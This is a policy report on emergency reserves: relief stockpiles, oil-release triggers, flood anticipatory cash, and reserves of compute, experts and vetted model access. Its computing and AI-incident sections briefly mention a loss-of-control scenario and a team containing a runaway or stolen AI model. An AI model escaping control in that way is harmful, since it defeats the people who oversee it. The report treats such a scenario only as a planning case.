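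Before Hurricane Melissa hit the Caribbean in October 2025, WFP had more than 2,000 pallets ready in Panama and more than 500 at a separate hub in Barbados. The depots then delivered 368 tonnes of tents, generators, blankets and other goods for nine organisations, enough by their own estimate for about 82,000 people. WFP was appealing for money to help up to 1.36 million people in the region, so these supplies could reach about 6% of that number.

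The depots take longer to replace goods than to send them out. In 2025 they took a median of 116 days to replace goods for their partners, almost twice the target of 60 and longer than the earlier baseline of 84. If a second storm struck two weeks after the first, as in 2017, most of the goods used in the first would not yet have been replaced. To shorten the wait, the network now keeps more supplier-owned goods at the depots, so that an agency can buy replacements on the spot.

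### Money and days saved by preparation

In the *UNICEF/WFP Return on Investment for Emergency Preparedness Study* (2015), the two UN agencies tried to measure whether this kind of preparation is worth the expense. The Boston Consulting Group carried out the study with British government funding, examining 49 investments in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan. The consultants estimated future emergencies from each country's history, calculated what the response would cost with and without each investment, and divided the saving by the amount invested. A result of 1 means the investment just pays for itself.

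The agencies had spent $5.6 million, and the model projected savings of $12.0 million, or about $2.10 for each dollar spent. Much of the projected saving came from repairing an airstrip at Tissi, in Chad, which cost $680,000 and was expected to save $5.2 million by avoiding helicopter flights in the rainy season. Without that repair, the return falls to about $1.40 per dollar. Stocks of goods bought abroad returned between $1.60 and $2.00 per dollar and saved 14 to 21 days on average.

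Later studies reported higher returns. Meyer, Calo and Sen (2026) summarise the earlier results alongside their own in *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study*.

| Year | What the study added | Saved per dollar | Average days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49 investments in three countries | $2.10 | 10 |
| 2017 | 35 investments in Niger, Myanmar and Uganda | $2.60 | 14 |
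| 2026 | 19 activities, some of them global | $3.40 | 25 |

The studies examined different investments with different methods, so the rise does not show that preparation is becoming more effective. The 2026 study includes more data systems and early warning, as well as money released when a disaster is forecast. Meyer and colleagues estimate that storing food in disaster areas saves 65 days.

All three studies compare a response with a hypothetical one in which nobody had prepared, and it is easy to overestimate the delays and costs of that hypothetical response. WFP staff also carried out the 2026 study, using information from WFP's country offices, and WFP raises money for such projects. WFP notes that the method leaves out the risk of conflict, so the study may understate the benefits in that respect.

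The return also depends on how likely the emergency is. WFP (2017) describes the 2015 result as the saving if the next emergency occurs. On that reading, a stock with a return of 2.1 needs about a 48% chance of being used before it expires to break even. A warehouse for a once-in-a-century earthquake could be worth having even if it loses money.

For a place like Puerto Rico, the most serious limit of the 2015 analysis is that it followed supplies only as far as the handover to local partners and assumed that the same number of people would get the same help in either case. It would therefore count a full warehouse in San Juan as saving nearly two weeks, even if the water then sat in a yard for seven weeks.

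Financial return can also be a poor guide to how much time an investment saves. One WFP logistics facility cost $8.2 million and yielded $9.4 million in benefits, a return of only 1.2, according to an annex to WFP's *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study*. It still saved 7 to 14 days each time WFP used it. The 2015 study deliberately put no monetary value on human life, so its returns exclude the lives saved by a faster response, which are the main reason to pay for one.

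## Who may activate a reserve, and on what trigger

A reserve stays in storage until someone with legal authority orders its use. Governments have handled that decision in three ways. They let one official decide under certain legal conditions, require several countries to agree, or set a threshold in advance and release help when a forecast crosses it.

### One official, within legal conditions

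In the United States, the president decides whether to sell oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in an emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Drawdown and sale of petroleum products* (2023), the president must first find that the sale is necessary because of either a "severe energy supply interruption" or the country's obligations under the treaty that created the IEA. The Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown* gives the legal definition of a severe interruption. It is a national energy shortage that, in the president's judgement, meets three conditions:

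- It is, or is likely to be, an emergency of significant scope and duration.
- It may do major harm to national safety or the economy.
- It results, or is likely to result, from an interruption in imported or domestic supplies, from sabotage or from an act of God.

Since 1992 the president has also been able to cite a price increase. An interruption counts as severe if an emergency has caused a significant drop in supply and a severe increase in prices, and the increase is likely to do major damage to the economy. These provisions do not quantify "significant", "severe" or "major", and they never require the president to act.

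Under a separate rule for smaller shortages, the government can sell up to 30 million barrels over 60 days if a shortage exists or is likely to develop and a release would directly help. The energy secretary must find that the sale will not stop the country from meeting its treaty obligations, and the defense secretary must find that it will not harm national security. The sale cannot take the stock below 252.4 million barrels. Congress lowered that floor from 500 million in four steps between 2016 and 2021, while it was ordering sales to raise revenue. The energy secretary can also lend oil, or sell up to 5 million barrels to test the system.

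The commander of US Transportation Command can activate any of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet's three stages with the defense secretary's approval, according to the U.S. Air Force. Air Mobility Command requests activation when it runs short of aircraft. The commander does not need a presidential finding, even for Stage III, which is meant for national mobilisation.

### Thirty-two governments and one vote

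The current version of the IEA's founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), contains a numerical trigger. If the members together lose, or can expect to lose, oil supplies equal to 7% of their normal consumption, each must cut its oil use by 7% and they must share the available oil. For a group that uses 45 million barrels a day, the trigger would be a loss of 3.15 million barrels a day.

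The agency's staff decide whether the loss has reached 7%. A committee of member governments then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, which represents all the members, then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide. The measures go ahead unless a special majority votes to stop or change them, and countries have 15 days to carry them out. The whole process can take up to 23 days.

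Members have also used a more flexible procedure, agreeing on a total and contributing to it in different ways. They used it in 1991 and again after Hurricane Katrina, according to Jus Cogens (2005). On 2 September 2005, four days after Katrina came ashore, they agreed to supply 2 million barrels a day for 30 days.

According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, agency staff estimate how much oil supply the market has lost, how much companies hold in stock and how much more producers could pump at short notice. They also consult industry experts. If the loss is large enough, the agency may recommend a release. It expects consultations with members to take a couple of days, though the IEA (2013) earlier wrote that they can take 24 hours if necessary.

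In 2026 the consultation took only a day, though the decision came 11 days after the war with Iran began. Member governments held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March and unanimously agreed to the 400-million-barrel release the next day, according to the IEA (2026). Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reported that Japan had said before the vote that it would release oil regardless. Members can always use their own stocks, so a failed vote would have prevented only a joint release.

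Each country's share depends on how much of the group's oil it consumes. Under plans submitted by 15 March, Asian and Pacific members would release oil immediately, while those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of the month (IEA, 2026). The Governing Board reviewed progress on 18 March, according to energy-pedia's *IEA confirms Member country contributions to collective action to release oil stocks* (2026).

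After that meeting, the IEA (2026) listed national contributions totaling 426 million barrels. The United States offered 172.2 million, or 40%, and Japan 79.8 million. Canada promised to produce an extra 23.6 million barrels instead of drawing on stocks. Britain offered 14 million by letting companies hold less oil than the law normally requires.

### A flood forecast that released money

In 2020 the United Nations tested an automatic trigger for flood aid on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. After a severe flood there in 2019, cash from the UN's emergency fund reached households about 100 days after the peak. In 2020 the agencies agreed on the trigger, the aid to provide and the funding before the flood. They had little more than two months to do so, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

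The plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), received final approval on 26 June. The fund set aside $5.34 million. Most of it was for WFP to send cash to poor households, and the rest paid for items such as animal feed, waterproof storage and hygiene kits. The plan used two thresholds at Bahadurabad, a measuring station where the river enters the flood plain:

- Readiness: a forecast made 10 days ahead gives more than a 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. The river reaches that flow about once in five years.
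- Activation: the national flood centre's five-day forecast shows the water rising more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, to over 20.35 metres.

Hassan (2021) explains in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* why the planners set the trigger at 0.85 metres above the danger level. When the river is a metre above that level, water covers the floors of many houses and people have to leave. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the planners set the trigger a little lower. The Centre for Humanitarian Data had tested the thresholds against past floods, and the agencies revised them before the season.

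A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day. On Saturday 4 July, the 10-day forecast showed a better-than-even chance of a severe flood between 14 and 16 July, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The fund had already prepared its approval letters and released the money within four hours, its fastest allocation ever. WFP began phoning households to check their details.

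The activation forecast came on 11 July, and WFP sent the first payments on 14 July. The river crossed the trigger level that same day, a day earlier than forecast. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53) through a mobile phone account, enough to buy food for roughly two weeks. The cash arrived an average of seven days before the flood peaked in the recipient's area.

The trigger worked better than the payment system. In June, WFP planned to pay 55,500 households directly. In July, it targeted 40,000, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. To save time, WFP had hired only one mobile payment company, bKash, so households without a working bKash account got nothing. The Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response* reports that the trial reached 321,715 of a planned 390,000 people across all agencies.

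### What the early cash changed

*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compares survey data from 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 on the same lists that it had excluded because of problems with their accounts. The table's figures for households with cash are the excluded group's average plus the estimated effect of the cash.

| Outcome | Without cash | With cash |
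|---|---|---|
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the previous day, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction out of 10, about three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Households that received cash also lost fewer animals. After five months, their adults were eating better than adults in the other group, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared.

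The largest effect, on days without food, is also the least certain, because people were recalling in December how hungry they had been in July. The study had no survey from before the flood, and the households that were paid were slightly better educated. The results were similar among people with no schooling, so education probably doesn't explain them, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure.

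The study shows that cash helped more than no cash, but not that cash before a flood is better than the same cash a week afterwards, because no group received the later payment. Among households paid on 14 July, those whose local flood peaked later did slightly better on two measures, but the differences could be due to chance. Pople and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning that came with it, since an unexpected payment from WFP in the flood season may have alerted people to the coming flood.

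### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a river floods severely in 20 years out of 100. Each alert costs $1 million in payments, and early help prevents $3 million of losses if the flood comes. Planners can choose a high threshold for alerts or a low one, which catches most floods but produces more false alarms.

| Over 100 years | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Floods caught, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
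| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Share of alerts followed by a flood | 67% | 83% |
| Net saving if an alert costs $1 million | $24 million | $18 million |
| Net saving if an alert costs $2 million | $0 | $6 million |

The low threshold is better when alerts are cheap, even though a third of them are false. When each alert costs $2 million, the high threshold is better. In general, if p is the chance that a flood follows an alert, B the loss that early help prevents and C the cost of an alert, acting pays when

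p × B > C.

Rare disasters make this much harder. If the river flooded only once in 50 years and the low threshold were just as accurate, it would catch 16 of the 20 floods in 1,000 years and raise 98 false alarms. Only 14% of alerts would be right, so at $1 million per alert, early help would have to prevent more than $7 million of losses for each flood caught to justify the cost.

A false alarm wastes unusually little when the aid is cash for poor families, because they can use it even if the river stays low. The Bangladesh Red Crescent ran a smaller scheme on the same river, and its trigger fired on 24 June 2020. It paid 3,789 households between 1 and 4 July, according to Gros. The late June wave stayed above the UN's trigger level for only 39 hours, but the families had the money when the larger flood arrived two weeks later. Grounding airliners for a false alarm would bring much less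 benefit for the money spent.

The UN's two thresholds also limited the cost of false alarms. Hassan applied them to the record since 1987 and found that the readiness threshold would have been met five times, but activation would have followed only twice. In the other three cases, the UN would have paid for preparations but not for the main cash transfers. In three other years, the river reached the activation level without an earlier readiness alert. The plan allowed for this by letting the five-day forecast release the money on its own.

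Thresholds also go out of date. The planners based theirs on a once-in-a-decade flood, but the river exceeded the trigger level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suspects that climate change and silt in the channel are the causes. If the river kept exceeding the trigger level that often, the fund would be paying for an emergency in most years. The agencies have kept using the scheme, and its trigger was reached again in July 2024, four days before a flood, according to ReliefWeb.

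### The argument over discretion

The best argument for discretion is that a rule covers only the events its writers imagined. A trigger written for shortages would have been no use in 2020, when the pandemic left the world with too much oil. The US Department of Energy used the Strategic Petroleum Reserve to store 32 million barrels for companies that year and returned 29.5 million the next, according to GAO.

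A published threshold also gives people a reason to influence the measurement that triggers a release. An oil company that wanted cheap government crude could delay its own shipments, and an enemy who knew the threshold could stay just below it. Even Bangladesh's forecast depended partly on judgement, because staff at the national flood centre entered some of the data by hand. Hassan recommended ending manual entry to improve accuracy and did not suggest that anyone had cheated.

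Automatic triggers work better when officials are slow or reluctant to act. On 4 July 2020, the national centre's five-day forecast showed the Jamuna River falling. A committee meeting that afternoon could reasonably have decided to wait, and the agencies would have lost a week of preparation.

Officials may also hesitate because activating a reserve means admitting that a problem is serious. In the first days of the war with Iran, the Trump administration played down the need for an oil release. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 8 March that the government would use the reserve "if it's needed". Diesel prices had their largest weekly rise on record in the week to 9 March. Two days later the administration ordered a release, which Argus Media interpreted as an acknowledgement that the war would disrupt energy markets for longer than the administration had expected.

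The same freedom lets a president use a reserve when there is no real emergency. Because no figure defines a "severe" price increase, a president worried about an election could treat a modest supply problem and expensive petrol as grounds for a sale. Trump said he was releasing oil in 2026 to lower prices, although the IEA describes its system as "not a tool for price intervention". That year's shortage was real, and high prices are now the main way a foreign disruption hurts Americans, so ruling out price as a reason would go too far. But oil sold to make petrol slightly cheaper is unavailable in the next war. Congress has even more freedom because it can change the law. Sales it ordered to raise revenue account for about a third of the oil released up to 2025.

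Strict conditions can also keep a reserve from being used, even in wartime. Agreements that required a declared mobilisation kept the US Army from calling on its reserve ammunition firms during the Vietnam War, and made the flying hospitals unavailable in the Gulf War. Lawmakers often add an escape clause to prevent this. *Conditions for release; plan*, the U.S. Code section on the separate US heating oil reserve, lets the president act when there is a dislocation in the heating oil market, but also in other circumstances. The IEA treaty lets members take any other emergency measure if they all agree.

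The choice between an automatic trigger and an official's decision depends largely on how good the forecast is and how much harm a false alarm does. An automatic trigger made sense in Bangladesh because river levels are easy to measure and the payments did some good in any case. An oil shortage is harder to define, and a mistaken release uses up stock that takes months to replace. Even then, a government could automate cheap preparations, such as booking transport or recalling crews, and leave the release itself to an official.

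Another option is to change what happens when nobody decides. Under the IEA treaty's 7% rule, reluctant governments have to vote against acting, while under the flexible procedure they can put off the meeting.

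## Computing capacity reserved for emergencies

Plans for a US computing reserve grew out of an improvised effort during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the White House science office, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and IBM decided to pool supercomputers for research on the virus. They launched the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 23 March and had it running a week after their decision, according to *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a Scientific American opinion article that argues for a permanent version.

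### Borrowed machines in 2020

Government laboratories, universities and companies in the consortium offered time on computers they already ran, and researchers applied for it through a single website. Reviewers judged the proposals, then staff matched each successful project to a suitable machine and helped the researchers get started. The organisers could set this up in a week largely because NSF already had a system for reviewing proposals.

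By October 2021 the consortium had 43 members with a combined capacity of more than 600 petaflops, or 600 million billion calculations a second. It had reviewed over 180 proposals, and more than 100 projects were running or complete. Some researchers modelled the structure of the virus or its spread, while others looked for drugs or planned deliveries of medical supplies.

The time to first delivery was longer than the week it took to set up the consortium, because researchers still had to write a proposal, win approval and get their software working on an unfamiliar machine. The National Science and Technology Council, which reviewed the effort in its 2021 blueprint, counted the projects but did not report how long they waited. It found that getting researchers to the point where they could concentrate on their work took substantial time and effort. A two-week wait would have mattered little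 to a pandemic project that ran for months, but it would make the computers useless for the first response in the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, where the government has to halt a system within 48 hours.

Other scientists' projects waited while the computers were used for research on the virus, and the staff who ran the consortium took on a much heavier workload. The council worried that diverting people and computers could harm the country's long-term competitiveness. It did not say how many projects were delayed or for how long, so it is unknown how much activating the consortium disrupted other work.

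The consortium also had no formal agreements with its members, which limited it to open, publishable research and ruled out confidential work for a drug company, for example. The council concluded that this model was inadequate for many of the most important uses of a reserve, including patient care, cybersecurity and defence. It also thought the consortium would have done more for patients if it had consulted the government's health and disaster agencies earlier.

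### The blueprint of 2021

The council's National Strategic Computing Reserve would replace these improvised arrangements with standing ones. Computing centres would agree terms before an emergency, and a small programme office would keep the agreements current, recruit volunteer experts and hold an exercise at least once a year. The office would also define what triggers activation in the crises it could foresee, and when the machines return to normal work. A separate federal body would approve each activation, including any that the office requested for an unforeseen crisis.

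The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software linking the different computers another $2 million. Nearly all the expense would come from extra machines. Agencies' experience with similar arrangements suggested that keeping a reserve takes 20% more capacity than ordinary work requires, so an agency that spends $500 million a year on computing would pay another $100 million.

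The extra machines would not stand idle. Under one option, the government would pay for additional capacity when a centre installed a new system, and the centre's usual researchers would use it between emergencies. In return, the centre would have to hand over a much larger share of the whole system during an emergency. If the emergency takes a share s of the enlarged system, the capacity left for ordinary work, as a multiple of what the centre would have had without the reserve, is

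1.2 × (1 − s).

If an emergency takes a sixth of the system, ordinary research still has as much capacity as it would have had without the reserve. If it takes half, research has 60% of that capacity. Researchers would feel a larger loss, because they would be used to the whole system and would now have half of it. The extra 20% compensates them in advance for lending their machines, but it fully covers only emergencies that take a sixth of the system or less.

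Some of the design reflects the open science of 2020. The council wanted the reserve to handle sensitive and proprietary work, but also expected users to provide a plan for putting their data and code in the public domain. That requirement would not suit a team examining a stolen AI model or a new method of attacking power stations. A reserve for such work would need separate rules, and probably a faster way to grant access than reviewing a written proposal.

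Only seven organisations and individuals answered the government's request for ideas. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, argued that a member should not be able to refuse when its machines match an identified need. It also warned that the crisis might disrupt the reserve's own computers. Spreading the reserve across several sites would help against a flood or a power cut, but less against a cyberattack that exploits software used at all of them.

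### A pilot office and one exercise

The government has since created a pilot office for the reserve, but five years after the blueprint, the office appears to be still planning the reserve. NITRD describes the office as an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid access, and the most recent activity NITRD lists is a workshop in March 2025. The office's listed members include the Army, the Department of Energy's science office, the National Institutes of Health and NSF, but not FEMA or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, both of which the council had said the consortium should have consulted sooner.

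The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the government, held a discussion on 21 August 2024 to test the idea of a national computing reserve. Twenty experts from universities and from agencies including FEMA, NASA and the US Geological Survey talked through two hypothetical disasters: a large leak of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest. According to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), the group saw many roles for the reserve in crises of different sizes, but its focus and scope remained undecided.

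IDA also reported that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate through the reserve, and recommended settling this before a crisis. Without contracts like the airlines', a computing office would have to ask each laboratory for machine time, as the consortium did in 2020, and a director might have a good reason to refuse.

Nobody moved a program between computers during the exercise, so it could not show how quickly the reserve would deliver computing capacity. In a test modelled on the military's surprise activations of cargo ships, organisers would call a centre without warning, ask it to clear part of its system and time how long an outside team took to get a useful result. IDA recommended holding further exercises with more detailed scenarios and seeking more advice from companies and universities.

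### Three proposals for AI in 2026

The blueprint was written for science in general, but the 2026 proposals are about AI and mostly about national security. In his 26 May letter for OpenAI, Lehane asked congressional leaders to address a shortage of what he called strategic compute. He meant dedicated machines and technical staff under government control. These would let the government run the most advanced models as soon as they became available. He compared this with the national oil reserve but conceded that the two differ.

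Lehane's example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security work. This is a fair argument for buying computers before a need arises. It is weaker evidence for a reserve, because the researchers were using Venado for their regular work, whereas oil in a reserve sits unused between emergencies. Lehane did not propose keeping any chips free, suggest a trigger for using them, or give a size or cost for the reserve.

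OpenAI would benefit from the policy because it can sell more on the Pentagon's classified networks if the government has more chips to run its models. It is one of eight companies that have agreed to put their AI on those networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Lehane could still be right about the shortage. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, also called compute a bottleneck in May and said that running out of it was what kept him awake.

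Major Katherine Carroll, the Space Force fellow at CSET, had argued against stockpiling chips the month before. In her view, a classified data centre built for a surge would be idle between crises, would push up prices by competing with commercial buyers, and might still be too small for a war with China. She pointed out that investors had put an estimated $320 billion into AI hardware in 2025. She wanted contracts that would let the military use commercial data centres in an emergency, much as it uses airliners.

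Under current rules, classified work may run only in dedicated environments that the government controls. The military's own centres employ only US citizens, while commercial centres may employ foreigners and have weaker physical security. Carroll proposed relying on software in an emergency to control who can see the data and to ensure that none of it remains afterwards. Google already protects some sensitive but unclassified government data this way. Carroll accepted that software controls can fail and asked the government to fund research on them, so the military could not yet use her plan for classified work.

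The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a similar plan in August for a Strategic Compute Reserve, which also draws on the airline programme. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance, then secure and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war. Like the air fleet's safety inspections, these slow checks would be done before an emergency, but this would mean paying for security at sites the military might never use.

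Neither Carroll nor the think tank's summary specifies how many chips would be handed over, at what price or by when. Carroll called the cost of her approach "modest" but gave no estimate. Both also leave open what would happen to the companies whose work has to stop. An airline can put a stranded passenger on a later flight, but a hospital that keeps its records on the provider's cloud may not be able to wait, so a contract would have to specify whose work the provider could interrupt.

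### How large a wartime surge was

The best evidence of a sudden need comes from the American air campaign against Iran. The Special Competitive Studies Project reports that, over the first 38 days, the military's classified AI workloads rose by 89% from one month to the next. The number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, rose by 4,425% to a peak of 20 billion a day. Stanley also reported a fourfold increase in network use and 894 million tokens a day in agentic work, where a model carries out a series of steps by itself.

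A planner who expected workloads to rise by 89% would want a little under twice normal capacity, while one who expected a 4,425% rise in tokens would want about 45 times normal capacity. The two measures probably cover different systems and activities, and the larger increase is partly due to a low starting point of about 440 million tokens a day.

The peak of twenty billion tokens a day is about 231,000 tokens a second. If one chip processed 1,000 tokens a second, 231 chips could handle the average flow, and at 100 tokens a second it would take about 2,300. Demand bunches at certain hours, and speeds vary greatly between models, so the military might have needed several times as many. Even that would be a small number for the largest commercial data centres. The difficulty was more likely a lack of chips approved for secret work than a lack of chips in the country, which supports the case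 for certifying sites in advance.

Carroll notes that retraining a model often takes thousands of chips, which have to work together for days or weeks. A reserve might therefore have enough capacity to run a model that answers analysts' questions, but not enough to retrain it if it needs repair.

### What the Pentagon and the spy agencies want to buy

The military is trying to buy far more compute than any of these proposals specifies. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened data centres at several sites, all approved for secret intelligence work, and their first set of chips and supercomputers. The arsenal would replace a system in which offices bought scattered clusters of chips as they needed them. The sum is about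 9% of the $320 billion that Carroll cites for private investment in 2025.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a larger figure, $46.0 billion, for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". This covers central computing facilities, regional centres near military commands at home and abroad, containers of computers that troops can move, and some facilities that contractors would own and operate. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the procurement budget has a $4.2 billion line of the same name, which received no funding in either of the two previous years. These figures probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the request.

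The intelligence agencies also want money. Lehane cited a New York Times report of 22 May that the White House had approved $9 billion for them to catch up on AI, and argued that the shortage called for more than a one-time request. Congress still has to provide the money. Intelligence budgets are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell what lawmakers have done with the $9 billion or how much of it would buy chips.

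The public descriptions of this compute include no reserve for emergencies. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support the growth of AI across the military and the rest of the federal government. Stanley describes demand from the troops as insatiable. If so, everyday work would fill new chips soon after they came online.

### What Congress has done with the request

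The Pentagon's request was fragile from the start because all $46.0 billion was one-time money. It depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, Senate appropriators were already playing down the chances of another such defence bill.

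In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding in its yearly defence bill, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. Munitions contracts account for $40.6 billion of that, missile defence for $9.4 billion and F-35 fighters for $5.7 billion. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, which would cover less than half of the AI Arsenal even if all of it went to AI infrastructure. The bill was still a draft on 19 November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*), and the final version could provide more.

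The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money gives companies no reason to expect steady orders. It added that almost a year after Congress provided the previous year's one-time defence money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee was writing mainly about weapons, but its objections apply well to data centres. A data centre needs electricity, staff and replacement chips every year, so a single payment could leave the military with buildings it cannot afford to run.

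The current stopgap law makes a quick start even harder, because stopgaps normally bar new programmes. Most of the AI Arsenal will remain a funding request until Congress passes a full-year bill or another reconciliation bill.

Chips are also of little use without software. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026), who discloses that his company sells AI planning software to the military, complained in July that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request for the Iran war had no dedicated money for such software. He says commands mostly buy it from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, which the war had drained. If he is right about the accounts, the war cut the money for AI tools in the same months that it multiplied their use.

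### How much would be free in an emergency

The table compares what the machines in each plan would do between emergencies with how an emergency team would obtain them.

| Plan | Ordinary use | How an emergency team gets access | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2021 | government-funded research | centres hand over a large share | 20% of computing budgets, plus $4 million a year |
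| Lehane, for OpenAI | government AI work | not specified | none |
| Carroll, at CSET | commercial customers | contract, under preset conditions | none |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | commercial customers | contract, in wartime | none |
| Pentagon's AI Arsenal | military and federal AI work | not specified | $29.5 billion |

Keeping machines busy is sensible, since an idle chip earns nothing and soon goes out of date. The question is how much work its owner can interrupt. Let C be the number of chips, u the share that is normally busy and k the share of the busy chips whose work can stop at once. The number available in an emergency is

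C × (1 − u + u × k).

Suppose the government owns 10,000 chips and 90% are busy. If nobody has agreed whose work can stop, it has 1,000 free chips. If it has arranged in advance to interrupt half of the routine work, it has 5,500. The agreement adds 4,500 chips to the reserve without buying any, although it disrupts the work of the users who lose their machines.

Training a model is much easier to interrupt than running a system that helps doctors or air defence crews make decisions. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop and later resume from the last copy, but the decision system has to keep running. The government could sort its users in peacetime by whether their work can be interrupted, and a computing centre could practise the switch during one of the blueprint's yearly exercises.

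Fewer chips would be available if the emergency came during a war. All 10,000 might already be in use, and commanders might agree to release only a fifth of them, or 2,000. In the Iran campaign, the military's own demand surged within weeks. A team trying to contain a runaway or stolen AI model would then compete with military operations for the same classified machines.

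## Responders, model access and replacement standards held ready for AI incidents

An AI emergency would also require people who can trace an attack and repair the damage, and models strong enough to help them. If the attack broke a standard that everyone relies on, they would need a replacement too. Governments and companies have started to prepare all three, mostly for cyberattacks.

### Experts under contract

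The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a set of contracts with private security firms, whose experts help after a major cyberattack. Its legal basis is the EU Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. As with FEMA's advance contracts, officials settle the terms before anyone needs help. The reserve covers serious cyber incidents in general, so an attack carried out by an AI system would presumably qualify.

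The EU Cybersecurity Reserve has a budget of €36 million over three years under an agreement that ENISA and the European Commission signed in August 2025, according to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*. That is €12 million a year, or about €440,000 for each of the 27 member states. If an expert cost €1,500 a day, the annual budget would buy 8,000 days of work. A team of 20 working for 30 days would use 600 of those days, so the reserve could handle about 13 such incidents a year, provided they did not all happen at once.

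According to ENISA's public description, *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, every firm first had to pass an ownership check. ENISA checked whether the firm was controlled by EU countries or their citizens, or by those of certain other eligible countries. Like the airlines' safety inspections, this work is slow and would be hard to do properly in an emergency.

The European Commission says the experts can help organisations in critical sectors such as health and energy, but a hospital under attack cannot call them in itself. Its country's cyber response team or crisis authority has to send a request to ENISA, according to eeNews Europe, and EU institutions go through their own response team, CERT-EU. ENISA then assesses the request. These steps stop countries from spending the budget on minor incidents, but they also delay the experts' work. ENISA's description sets no deadline for the experts' arrival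 and records no activation, so it doesn't show how fast the reserve works.

The reserve is also new, and was due to start operating by late 2025, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve* reported that the EU's member governments agreed on 15 June 2026 to let Ukraine use it. Ukraine is at war and could easily need a large share of the reserve's €12 million a year.

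If no major attack comes, ENISA can convert the unused expert days into prevention and preparation work, such as testing a hospital's network for weaknesses. The spending is then useful even in a quiet year, much like steady orders at a warm factory.

However, using leftover days for preventive work late in the year could tie up the experts needed for an attack. Suppose 6,000 of the 8,000 days are left at the end of September and the firms have 100 experts, who each work 20 days a month. Using all the days by the end of December would keep every expert busy from 1 October, so none would be free if an attack came in November. A contract could avoid this by letting ENISA pull experts off preventive work when an attack begins. It would also need to give the reserve priority over the firms' other clients, who would probably want the same experts during a widespread attack.

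### Early access to strong models

A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to both attackers and defenders. AI companies try to give defenders a head start by lifting a model's safeguards only for vetted users, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

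Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions. Under the terms it announced in November 2026, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Approved defenders therefore get a model that refuses less often but is no more intelligent.

The time a company takes to approve a defender can matter as much as who qualifies. Let H be the number of days between the model's release to vetted defenders and the day attackers have something equally good. Let A be the days a defender waits for approval, F the days it takes to find a flaw, and R the days it takes to write a repair and install it everywhere. Early access prevents an attack only if

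A + F + R < H.

If H is 120 days, F is 30 and R is 60, a two-week approval leaves 16 days to spare, while a 45-day approval makes the repair 15 days late. A hospital that has to wait for its supplier's repair, and then for a night when it can switch off the machines, might have an R of 150 days. Giving the hospital direct access to the model would not help much. Giving access to the companies that write its software would help more, as long as they also had the compute to run the model.

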